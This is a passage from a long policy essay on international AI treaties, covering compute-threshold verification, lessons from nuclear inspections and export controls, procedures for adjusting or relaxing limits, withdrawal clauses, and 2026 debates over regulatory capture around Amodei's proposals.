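|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Almost 0% | 2% | Almost 0% |
| 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 29% | 87% | 1% |
| 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 80% | 98% | Over 99% |

The band subjects the developer at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to an audit, but it nearly eliminates the risk of a false accusation. Starting the band at 6 × 10²⁴ would cut the 1.2 × 10²⁵ developer's chance of avoiding an audit from 2% to under 1%. But it would also raise the share of developers at 5 × 10²⁴ who face one from 2% to 16%. The right starting point depends on how expensive the audits are and how much harm a missed violation could do.

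Developers could also report themselves when they expect a run to enter the band, which would let auditors watch the training instead of reconstructing it later. The calculation works only for honest mistakes. If a developer hides some of its chips, every estimate based on its records will be too low, and repeating the estimate won't correct the error.

### Lessons from nuclear inspections

Nuclear inspectors have dealt with hidden facilities for decades. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how they check compliance with agreements against the spread of nuclear weapons. Each state declares how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors then measure the material, compare buildings with their plans and install surveillance equipment. To find undeclared sites, they rely heavily on tips from national intelligence agencies, which have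 satellites and spies. About 300 sensor stations around the world detect the sound waves and airborne particles from nuclear tests.

Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest systems of this kind, though they have faced at most a few known attempts at serious cheating. Weaker early systems did fail. Inspections under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty at first focused on declared facilities and repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections, and governments responded by making the system much stronger. According to Wasil and colleagues, an opposition group exposed Iran's secret programme in 2002.

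Even a careful audit of declared chips would also miss undeclared ones. An AI agreement would need a separate search for undeclared data centres, a right to visit suspicious sites at short notice, and protection for employees who report them. None of these measures would apply to a state that stayed outside the agreement, as Israel, which has undeclared nuclear weapons, has stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

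States can secretly break an agreement that has no inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention relies on states to report on themselves, and the Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme until defectors revealed it. The United States later rejected a proposed system of checks, partly to protect companies' proprietary information.

Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Western governments were far too confident that the country had weapons of mass destruction. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* uses this case to argue against escalating a dispute over ambiguous technical evidence. It recommends testing an AI verification system beforehand to learn what typically sets off false alarms. The two sides should also agree on a series of increasingly intrusive checks that ends with a finding of either technical error or deliberate cheating.

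Inspections can reveal secrets, but states have agreed to share sensitive information before. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. The address of a data centre seems less sensitive than that, though an AI company would worry more about inspectors seeing its code and its customers' data.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a possible solution. Devices on a data centre's network would record evidence of what its chips were doing. The inspected side would keep the recordings and give the inspectors only cryptographic fingerprints of them, so it could not alter a recording later without being found out. Inspectors would then pick some recordings at random, and the inspected side would load them into a secure system that both sides trusted. The system would release only an answer in an agreed format,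 such as whether the chips were training a model or serving customers.

The comparison with nuclear weapons has limits. Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium and notice that some is missing, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place. There may also be less time to respond to a violation. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that taking several days to detect one could be too slow, because AI systems might improve very quickly once a state broke the agreement. Disclosures every two weeks would be too infrequent to address that danger.

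Baker is fairly optimistic about checking compliance with rules on training that needs thousands of specialised chips. His rough calculations suggest that direct inspections could cost about the same as nuclear inspections, or less. That depends on preparation, especially developing methods that protect secrets. He recommends starting with a limited system that has the authority to expand, because the strongest nuclear systems all grew out of weaker ones. Nuclear inspectors, for example, began with research reactors and only later covered all of a state's nuclear facilities.

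*Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), by the blogger David (in Somerville), who does not claim to be an expert, concludes that the technical tools for verifying AI workloads aren't ready to use yet. A treaty to pause training today would probably have to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites to check that they stayed off. Better tools would let the owners turn them back on to serve customers during the pause.

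## Changing the line after the agreement is signed

Even perfect inspections would miss dangerous models if the limit they check no longer tracks danger. The Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, calls this "governance misspecification", which *The Governance Misspecification Problem* defines as a legal rule relying unsuccessfully on a proxy. Such a rule may cover too much, too little, or both. A compute threshold tends to do both as chips get cheaper and algorithms improve.

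Sometimes an agreement's wording is wrong from the start. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned placing nuclear weapons in orbit. The Soviet Union then developed a missile that entered an orbital path but came down before completing an orbit, so it was never legally "in orbit". The Soviet Union did not agree to a ban covering such missiles until 1979. In other cases the wording works at first but becomes outdated as technology changes.

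### Computer export limits in the 1990s

The United States restricted exports of supercomputers because buyers could use them to design missiles and nuclear weapons. It defined supercomputers by their speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The limits below come from *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress. Those from 1996 onward applied to civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia.

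| Date of the change | Speed above which an export needed a licence |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, doubling about once a year. By 2004 an ordinary new desktop computer ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, or 30 to 60 times the speed that had defined a supercomputer in 1992. The last limit in the table matched the speed of a popular server with 32 of the new Itanium chips, and that server reportedly prompted the change. Officials seem to have chosen limits to fit the products on sale.

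Congress slowed part of this process. Exporters also had to notify the government before selling computers above a second, lower limit, and a 1997 law required the president to report to Congress and then wait six months before raising that limit. An increase to 6,500 MTOPS took effect in early 2000, just as the president announced the next one, to 12,500. That increase took effect on August 14, and sixteen days later Congress received the report on another, to 28,000.

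Raising the limit faster would not have kept the controls effective, because buyers could link many slower computers into a cluster. Congress's auditors made this point in GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000). People had already built clusters from readily available parts that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, when the limit for a single machine was 28,000. The auditors also criticized the president's reports for not explaining how military uses of computers at the new limits would affect national security. The government had promised to review its policy every six months, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000), but frequent reviews are of little use if nobody asks whether the limit still serves its purpose.

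Officials found it much harder to change the unit of measurement than the numerical limit. In January 2001 President Clinton supported ending the controls, since no meaningful standard was available, but kept them because the law required it. An international group of exporting countries approved a new measure of computing speed in December 2005. McLoughlin and Fergusson warned that the United States might need Congress's approval to adopt it, because existing law referred to the old measure, MTOPS. The government replaced MTOPS in 2006, years after clusters had made it useless.

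### Five procedures for changing a limit

An AI agreement could copy one of several procedures, listed here from the most rigid to the most flexible:

| Procedure | Who can block a change | Shortest time for a change to take effect |
|---|---|---|
| Amendment of the Non-Proliferation Treaty | Any nuclear-weapon state in the treaty, and about 30 others | As long as the necessary states take to ratify |
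| Adjustment under the Montreal Protocol | Just over a third of the countries voting, or half of either developing or other countries | About a year after the proposal |
| EU AI Act | The Commission, by not acting; afterwards the European Parliament or the member governments | About three months after the Commission's decision, unless both waive their objections sooner |
| Draft treaty with a technical agency | Half of the agency's council | Immediately, for 30 days |
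| Automatic formula | Nobody, unless the agreement allows an override | On the date the formula sets |

Article VIII of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* (UNODA) requires a majority of all members to approve an amendment, including every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty and every member on the International Atomic Energy Agency's 35-member board. The same states must then ratify the amendment, and it binds other members only once they ratify it too. The treaty has never been amended. The 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests had already given its original parties a veto, since its text in Hansard (1963) requires all of them to vote for an amendment. Under the later treaty banning all nuclear tests, a single vote against an amendment defeats it, according to an analysis on the website of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

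The privileged states in such a system can already veto any change to their own privileges, so they don't need to capture anything. Vetoing a change to a list of five countries leaves the list as it was, but a compute limit that isn't updated gets looser as algorithms improve. If the United States and China each had a veto, either could weaken the agreement by refusing to update the limit, though they might still insist on a veto as a condition of joining.

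Article 2(9) of the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* sets out a much more flexible procedure for adjusting its controls on these chemicals. Members receive a proposed adjustment at least six months before they meet. They try to reach consensus, and if they fail, they can adopt the adjustment by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both the developing countries and the others. The decision binds every member, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after members receive formal notice.

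This procedure turned a modest agreement into a strict one. The original protocol would have halved the use of CFCs, the main ozone-depleting chemicals, from mid-1998. The current text required developed countries to stop using them by 1996, except for essential uses. Members had adjusted the protocol at seven meetings by 2018.

The Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure would be rather slow for AI. Members agreed on the first adjustments on June 29, 1990, and they took effect on March 7, 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). Including the six months' notice beforehand, the process took about 14 months. If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, a compute limit could be 15 times too loose by the time an adjustment takes effect.

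The quick procedure also applies only to chemicals already on the protocol's lists. Adding a new one takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Members agreed to add hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerants, in 2016, but the United States did not ratify the amendment until 2022. An AI agreement with the same two procedures could lower its compute threshold for all members in about a year, but adding a test of hacking ability might take far longer.

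The voting rule determines who could control this procedure. At first, the two-thirds majority had to represent at least half of all consumption of the chemicals, which gave the largest users a strong position. An amendment reproduced by UNEP, the UN Environment Programme, replaced this condition with the two separate majorities. If an AI agreement weighted votes by computing power, a few countries with most of the chips would control the limit. If each country had one vote, states without frontier developers could impose limits that would barely affect them. Requiring separate majorities of states with and without frontier developers would prevent both outcomes but make deadlock more likely.

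The EU's AI Act lets the Commission change the compute threshold by a "delegated act", without new legislation. The European Parliament and the member governments then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. In February an internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Two months later the Commission still had not committed to a change, as Bertuzzi reported, so having a quick procedure doesn't mean the Commission will use it. Lobbyists also have only one institution to persuade at the first stage. The arrangement works within the EU, where courts and elected politicians can restrain the Commission, but the United States and China have no such common institutions.

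The draft treaty that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would create an international agency whose director-general could change a compute threshold immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the agency's council approved it. The council would have 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and would vote if it could not reach consensus within 24 hours. Ten members would be a quorum, so as few as six votes could change the global limit.

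Neither the United States nor China could block such a vote alone, so it is hard to imagine either accepting the arrangement. Scher and colleagues start instead with a council of just those two countries, and argue that an agreement is easiest to modify when few parties have to consent. Presumably either country could block a change. In the 15-member version, a two-thirds vote of the council appoints or recalls the director-general, so a bloc of states could replace one who resisted it. Sensibly, the agency would test models trained within the limits to see whether the limits need revising. This would address the auditors' complaint about computer exports, since reviewers would look at what the models can do.

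A formula can lower the limit without a vote. For example, a limit could start at 10²⁵ FLOP and fall threefold every year, to 3.3 × 10²⁴ after one year and 1.1 × 10²⁴ after two. Developers could plan for this from the day of signing. But if the compute needed for a capability actually fell tenfold a year, the limit would be 11 times too high after two years, and the error would keep growing.

Drafters could instead base the formula on measurements. For example, the limit could follow the least compute any developer has used to match a reference model on an agreed index. That would correct the error, but developers could delay a stricter limit by keeping their most efficient training runs secret, and the organisation that calculates the index would greatly influence the law. An override by a large majority would be a sensible safeguard.

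### When to relax a limit

Finke considers how parties should decide that a limit on training compute is no longer needed. In Finke's scenario, NATO's members and China have signed an agreement, while some states outside it have much weaker but still significant AI programmes. A "relaxation condition" is a condition for raising the limit, and raising the limit far enough would amount to ending the agreement.

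Finke surveys the ending clauses of agreements on nuclear weapons, missile defence, biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer. None of the clauses sets criteria for ending the whole treaty. They mainly cover states that want to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose.

The study therefore proposes four criteria for judging a relaxation condition, in this order of importance:

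1. **Accuracy**: it should show whether the parties have dealt with the risks, even if companies try to satisfy it only on paper.
2. **Preservation of sovereignty**: states should keep a plausible way out if their assessment of AI changes.
3. **Verifiability**: everyone should be able to tell whether the condition has been met.
4. **Precedent**: earlier agreements should have used something similar successfully.

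This order of criteria depends on Finke's assumption that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s and expect large economic benefits from it. Stronger fears would make the last three criteria less important. Rival governments might reasonably put verifiability above sovereignty, because a right to leave helps a state little if it cannot tell whether its rival has cheated.

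Progress in preparedness is the only condition that Finke grades as high on accuracy. Preparedness means both safety research and society's ability to cope with more powerful AI. It is difficult to specify how much progress is enough. In one experiment Finke describes, testers spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. An agreement that relied on the first result would have relaxed its limit too soon.

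A fixed end date is easy to verify and has plenty of precedent, but the limit would expire whether or not AI has become safer. A period without AI accidents is weak evidence that lifting the limit would be safe, because it doesn't show what would happen without the limit. Someone who wanted to keep the limit could also cause an accident deliberately.

Finke recommends a five-year agreement during which a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing the restrictions. These conditions would have to address catastrophic misuse, severe harm to society and AI systems that escape human control. If the parties could not agree on the organisation's proposal after five years, they could extend the agreement for two more years or end it.

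This is a reasonable start, since nobody can write good conditions today, but it leaves two problems. First, a state that wants the limits to end might only have to reject every proposal and then refuse an extension. Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty avoided this by requiring members to decide by majority vote, after 25 years, whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. Letting it expire was not an option, and in 1995 the members extended it indefinitely.

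A compute limit also needs to be lowered while the experts are at work. If the compute needed for a capability fell to a third of its previous level each year, a limit left unchanged for five years would end up permitting capabilities that initially required about 240 times the limit. Finke acknowledges that AI would keep improving under a fixed limit, but the recommendation has no procedure for lowering it.

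### Leaving the agreement

Finke would let a state withdraw with four months' notice if extraordinary events justified it. The notice period is meant to give members time to stay ahead of a state outside the agreement that acquires enough chips for a training run at the limit and begins building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a member that gave notice when construction began would be free of the agreement by the time the outsider was ready. The notice period would be shorter than most, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements in an earlier study.

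A country withdrawing from the Non-Proliferation Treaty must give three months' notice and state the extraordinary events that led to its decision. North Korea gave notice in 1993, suspended its withdrawal before the period ended, and announced its withdrawal again in 2003. Many governments still don't recognise that withdrawal. The Washington Naval Treaty had a two-year notice period, and one country's notice ended the treaty for everyone. Japan gave notice in 1934, and the limits on battleships expired at the end of 1936.

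Four months' notice may be too short to protect the states that stay. If the agreement let countries keep their chips, a departing state could use that time to prepare a huge training run and start it the day after the notice period ended. The draft that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* requires 12 months' notice, during which the state must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. That would protect the other states much better if the departing state complied. But it might refuse, and Finke expects violations to become more likely when an agreement preserves too little sovereignty.

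If every state capable of frontier development had joined, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause. International law generally doesn't let a state withdraw from a treaty without such a clause, unless the parties meant to allow it or the treaty's nature implies a right to withdraw. A state can also invoke a narrow exception for a fundamental change of circumstances that the parties did not foresee. Finke thinks an outsider gaining a realistic chance of overtaking the members might qualify. But drafters who had discussed this danger at length could hardly claim later that nobody foresaw it.

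### Treaty text, annexes and majorities

Agreements often put technical details in an annex that members can change more easily than the main text. In the draft that accompanies the book, the conference of all members can revise annexes on the council's recommendation, but the treaty's articles can be changed only if no member objects. The draft puts its numbers in the articles for clarity, though its writers say such details might go elsewhere. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, for instance, left the details of inspections to separate agreements between each country and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

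The main text of an AI agreement should contain its purpose, the parties' basic promises and the voting rules. The thresholds belong in an annex, along with the method of counting compute, the list of tests and the formula for comparing different chips. The history of MTOPS is a good reason to put the unit of measurement there too. But changing the unit can affect who is covered more than changing the number, so replacing training compute with a capability index should require a larger majority than adjusting the threshold.

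The text could also limit how much members can change the annex. One decision might change a threshold by at most a factor of three, and any larger change would require an amendment. Otherwise a majority could abolish the agreement in practice by raising the threshold above any run that a developer could afford.

*The Governance Misspecification Problem* recommends stating a rule's purpose in its text and regularly reviewing whether the rule still achieves it. It concedes that there is little evidence on how well purpose clauses work, and that agencies often treat reviews as a formality. In a treaty, a purpose clause would at least give reviewers a specific question to answer, such as whether the limit still prevents training of models that can automate AI research, which is more useful than asking whether the limit is up to date.

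Lowering a limit and raising it may also need different majorities, because the mistakes have different consequences. Developers lose time and money if a limit is too strict for a year, but if it is too loose, someone may publish a dangerous model, and tightening the limit later can't undo that.

Under the original Montreal Protocol, reprinted in UNEP's *Article 2*, members could adjust the controls by a two-thirds vote representing at least half of total consumption. To cancel the planned halving of CFCs, they needed a two-thirds vote representing at least two-thirds of consumption. A group of countries with 40% of consumption could therefore block the cancellation, but its consumption alone was not enough to block stricter controls.

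An AI agreement with a 15-member council might require eight votes to lower the limit on training and 12 to raise it. But if the council lowered the limit after a frightening test result that turned out to be an error, four members could keep the lower limit in place, perhaps because they had no frontier developers of their own or wanted to hold back a rival. To prevent this, a reduction made by eight votes could expire after six months unless 12 members confirmed it. Thresholds that only trigger reporting don't need this protection, so a simple majority could move them in either direction.

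### The cost of a line that moves

A limit that officials can change quickly is harder for companies to evade but also harder for them to plan around. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and Nvidia modified two of its chips to comply. On October 17, 2023, the Commerce Department announced a ban on selling the modified chips to China too, and it took effect within a week. The commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, said that if a company redesigned a chip around a limit, she would control the new chip "the very next day". The ban closed a loophole but left Nvidia with products designed for a market where it could no longer sell them.

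Investors in data centres have more at stake, because they need several years to recover their money. If a council could cut the training limit at any time, investors might demand higher returns or build in countries outside the agreement. The risk is smaller if they can still use the same chips to serve customers.

Governments accept a limit as part of a bargain. In 1993 the United States had an agreement with Japan that limited the speed of computers for export. It raised its own limit to 2,000 MTOPS (million theoretical operations per second) without Japan's consent. Japan protested and raised its limit only to 1,500. The disagreement did little harm between allies, but rivals would be more suspicious of such a change. Japan would hardly have accepted a smaller fleet in the Washington Naval Treaty if other countries could have voted to change the ratio the following year.

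Limiting the timing and size of changes would help. Suppose an agreement allowed changes only on January 1 and July 1, by no more than a factor of three each time. The limit could fall ninefold in a year, which would nearly keep up with a tenfold yearly fall in the compute needed for a capability. A company planning a run a year ahead would know that it would still be legal if it used less than a ninth of the current limit. Emergency powers like the director-general's would weaken this guarantee. The agreement should therefore at least let developers finish runs that inspectors had already approved, unless the emergency concerned those runs.

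## Limiting the advantage the line gives to early leaders

However easily members can revise a limit, somebody is already ahead on the day it takes effect. Critics of AI regulation often suspect that protecting this lead is the real aim. They call it regulatory capture, meaning that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. The charge has three premises:

1. The leading developers help to write the definition of who is restricted.
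2. Complying costs them less, relative to their size, than it costs smaller rivals.
3. The limits keep those rivals from catching up.

Any of these can be true without the others, and which ones are true depends on whether the rule burdens leaders, licenses them or sets a cap for everyone.

### The dispute over Amodei's proposals

In September 2026 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that outside evaluators should work inside frontier companies, that companies in democratic countries should agree on limits to the rate of progress, and that governments should seek an agreement with authoritarian rivals. Competitors who jointly decide how fast to develop their products may break antitrust law, so Amodei also suggested limited exemptions for cooperation on safety, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*

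David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, answered in a post that Anthropic and OpenAI could slow down without anyone's permission because they were the frontier. In the post, which Townhall reprinted in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he also accused the companies of wanting a cartel, and of wanting evaluators with ties to Anthropic to police competitors that were not even at the frontier.

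A company that slows down alone, though, gives up part of its lead without reducing the danger from its rivals' models. Anthropic has postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei calls this delay "very substantial" because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

Sacks made a more specific objection to Amodei's second essay, of November 30. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes him as saying that the plan would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and would not work at all for the many small custom models that businesses use. But Amodei's proposed law would apply only to frontier companies, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. That answers most of the objection as long as small models are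 fairly harmless. VandeHei and Allen add that safety advocates also worry about small models that anyone can download and modify. If regulators come to share this worry, they will want to extend the rules to those models, and Sacks's objection will be much stronger.

Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) argues for product liability instead of audits, since a company's liability depends on what its products do. Amodei wants both, in a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes with approval in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Liability would be even weaker under an international agreement, because victims in one country would have to collect damages from a company in another, and no company could pay for a real catastrophe.

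Other critics want regulation but don't want companies to write it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes that Amodei is sincere but finds that every proposal happens to benefit Anthropic. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, also thinks the United States needs regulation and should not leave it to Anthropic and OpenAI. Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project, which opposes corporate influence on government, told Chalfant (2026), in *Debatable*, that AI companies should be subject to regulation but should not write it. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, replied in the same article that governments know too little about AI to regulate it without the industry's help, and that uninformed rules could cause harm.

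The critics got better evidence in October, when Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, the government could have blocked a model only to prevent an imminent catastrophe, defined as damage above $1 billion or more than 50 people dead or badly hurt, and officials would have had to ask a federal judge. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the bill could have made it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today.

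Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft put the company's published framework into legislative language and left out some things the company would like to see in law. Mowshowitz was not satisfied with the reply, which he prints in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026). The company said it would revise the bill, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). In his November essay, Amodei then took a different position on state laws, arguing that states should be free to go further than a federal law in most areas.

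Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, read the weak shutdown power more charitably. He thought it might be sensible if one feared that a president would use a stronger power against a company he disliked. After the November essay, Bullock was harsher. He pointed out that this was the only federal bill Anthropic had supported and predicted that the company would keep opposing strong ones.

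A third group of critics thinks Amodei asks for far too little. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced development until Congress passes comprehensive regulation. Andrew Yoon of the safety nonprofit CivAI, quoted by the news site Common Dreams, says nothing in Amodei's plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of AI Futures Project argue that nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model will become, so approving models one at a time could let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval".

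Westover and Sheffield call this outcome regulatory capture. Sacks uses the same term, but he fears rules that are too hard for small companies to meet, while they fear rules that are too easy for large ones. One licensing system could have both faults if it required a lot of paperwork but approved almost everyone who could afford to produce it.

### Where the charge holds

| Premise | Rule that burdens leaders | Rule that licenses leaders | Cap on everyone |
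|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders help write the definition | They have reason to weaken the duties | They have reason to require what they already do | They have reason to put the cap above their own plans |
| Complying costs them less | True, unless the rule spares small firms or charges by size | True, and a newcomer also pays for the wait | Mostly false, because leaders own most of the chips that the cap affects |
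| The limit freezes their lead | Usually false | True if licences are hard to get | Depends on how high the cap is |

Leading states, like leading companies, help to write the rules. The United States and the Soviet Union co-chaired the conference that negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They submitted identical drafts to the conference, and these became the treaty after some amendments.

When a leading developer helps write a rule, its influence may be less visible in the definition of who is covered than in the rest of the text. The framework behind Anthropic's bill had a stricter compute threshold than California's law, so its coverage left little to object to, but it was weak in what it let the government do to covered developers. A licence can favour the leader if its conditions match what the leader already does, which is Karpf's complaint about mandatory testing. A cap is harder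 to slant unnoticed, because a company preparing a run of 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have an obvious motive for proposing a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP.

Negotiators can use developers' knowledge without letting them write the agreement. Developers could submit evidence in public, and officials could publish with each draft a list of the known developers it would cover and what each would have to stop doing.

Suppose tests, audits and resident evaluators cost every developer $20 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company earning $20 billion and 10% for one earning $200 million. A $500 million revenue threshold would exempt the smaller company, but once it grew to that size it would suddenly have to pay 4% of its revenue. Instead, each developer could contribute the same share of its revenue to a common pool that pays the inspectors. This would also address a weakness in Anthropic's draft, which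 would let developers pay their auditors directly as long as the pay did not depend on the results.

A licence also makes developers wait for approval, and a pool can't cover the cost of that wait. An established developer can sell its existing models in the meantime. A newcomer has nothing to sell, so its investors have to fund the wait without knowing the outcome.

Licensing is the only kind of restriction that clearly preserves a leader's advantage, because a government that must approve each entrant can stop approving them. Townhall's article on regulatory capture gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines for 40 years and never approved a new major carrier. Duties that apply only to the leaders slow them down and help everyone else catch up.

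### What a universal cap takes from the leader

A cap on training compute can remove the advantage in model size that comes from owning more chips, even though it looks neutral because the same number applies to everyone. Suppose the cap is 10²⁵ FLOP per model, Company L owns a million H100 chips and Company F owns 100,000. At the chip speed assumed earlier, L could put 10²⁷ FLOP into one model in 29 days, and F could put in 10²⁶ in the same time. Under the cap, both must stop at 10²⁵ FLOP, which L reaches in seven hours and F in three days.

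L's extra chips are still useful. In those 29 days, L could train about 100 models at the limit while F trained ten, and so learn more about which methods work. It could also serve ten times as many customers. To remove these advantages, an agreement would have to limit total research compute as well as the compute in each training run, and perhaps also the number of model copies a company may run.

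L also keeps its data and methods. If its methods are three times as efficient as F's, L's largest legal model is as good as one that F would need 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Before the cap, F could make up for worse methods by renting more chips. Under the cap, it has to discover the better methods, hire people who know them or wait for somebody to publish them. A universal cap can therefore hurt a rich follower more than a poor one.

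The cap's height relative to existing models matters most. If the cap is above every existing model, L reaches it first and F follows, so the lead shrinks. But suppose L already has an exempt model that was trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. F can match it only by becoming five times as efficient. That would take about eight months if efficiency improves tenfold a year, or about a year and a half if it improves threefold.

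This assumes that the cap stays fixed. A cap meant to contain danger has to fall as algorithms improve. If it falls at the same rate as they improve, the best new model anyone may build never gets better, and L's exempt model stays ahead permanently. Drafters who want a falling cap should therefore put an end date on the exemption or require old models to pass the same capability test as new ones. They should also stop L from using the exempt model to produce training data for its successors. Otherwise L's new models would benefit from a larger training run than anyone else may carry out.

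The United States leads China by much more in computing power than in models. Amodei wrote in his November essay that US developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, as Freedom Bunker reports, and AI Futures Project estimated the lead at four to eight months. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's site at Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. These are single sites, not national totals, but the ratio of about 14 to 1 suggests that the United States has more to lose from a cap on the size of training runs.

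Under a cap, the United States would give up the chance to use its chips to extend its lead. It would keep its current lead for a while, and it could still run many more copies of its models. China would not be left far behind, but it would still have fewer chips. Neither side would clearly get a bad deal, which is some reason to think a cap is negotiable.

Sacks argues that China would race ahead if American developers paused, according to Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*. This is an argument against a unilateral pause, and it doesn't apply to a cap that binds both countries unless China cheats or refuses to join. Sacks considers China very unlikely to join a global agreement, but its decision may depend largely on what it is offered. Amodei wants to keep export controls on chips and limit Chinese access to foreign data centres while negotiating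 on safety. China would then have to accept the agreement's restrictions while still being denied the hardware.

### The nuclear bargain and its record

Negotiators of the Non-Proliferation Treaty faced the same difficulty. In 1967 a Polish delegate, Andrzej Konopacki, asked what countries without nuclear weapons would receive for giving them up. He answered that everyone would be safer if the weapons did not spread. Many governments wanted more, and the treaty included two promises to them.

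Article IV promised "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge for peaceful nuclear energy. In Article VI, all members committed to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament. Burma's delegate had asked for firmer commitments, including a ban on all tests, an end to making material for bombs, and the eventual destruction of all stockpiles. The superpowers refused, arguing that nobody could promise the result of negotiations that had not yet happened.

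The duties were unequal in smaller ways too. Inspections were compulsory only for states without nuclear weapons. West Germany complained that this would give the nuclear powers' reactor industries an unfair commercial advantage, so the United States and Britain, and later the Soviet Union, volunteered their civil sites for inspection. The inspectors had a limited budget and did not treat these sites as a priority, according to *Aims, Limitations and Achievements*.

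The treaty has done well at limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. President Kennedy had expected more than 20 nuclear-armed states by the 1970s, and there are nine today. Civil nuclear power also spread, with reactors in 56 countries by 2008. But Iran complained for years that the United States was denying it the technology that Article IV promises, while American officials suspected Iran of seeking a bomb. The same conflict would arise over AI chips, which are just as useful for training a forbidden model as a permitted one.

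The treaty's effect on disarmament is harder to judge. The world's nuclear stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000, mainly because Washington and Moscow cut their own arsenals, but the treaty didn't require them to reach any particular number. Before members extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995, ten states without nuclear weapons argued for only another 25 years, because a permanent extension would seem to accept permanent nuclear powers. The nuclear states offered a test ban by 1996 and the "ultimate goal" of eliminating their weapons, with no timetable for elimination. The test ban has still not entered into force. After 1995 the other members could no longer threaten to let the treaty lapse, which had been their best means of pressure.

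India objects that the Non-Proliferation Treaty stops new countries from getting nuclear weapons but lets the original five build as many as they like. Outlook India's *Inbuilt Bias* summarises this as preventing horizontal proliferation while legitimising the vertical kind. That description of the treaty is accurate, although a rival suspicious of India's motives could say that India simply wanted a bomb, and it did build one. India could not have become a recognised nuclear-weapon state through good conduct, because Article IX(3) bases that status on a date.

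India eventually obtained much of the benefit of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without joining it. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group let its members sell India civil nuclear technology, although India kept its nuclear weapons. States that had given up the option of building such weapons in return for civil technology could fairly question whether they had benefited. If an AI agreement promises chips to members, suppliers need to resist making the same kind of exception for a useful ally.

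### Article 5 of the Montreal Protocol

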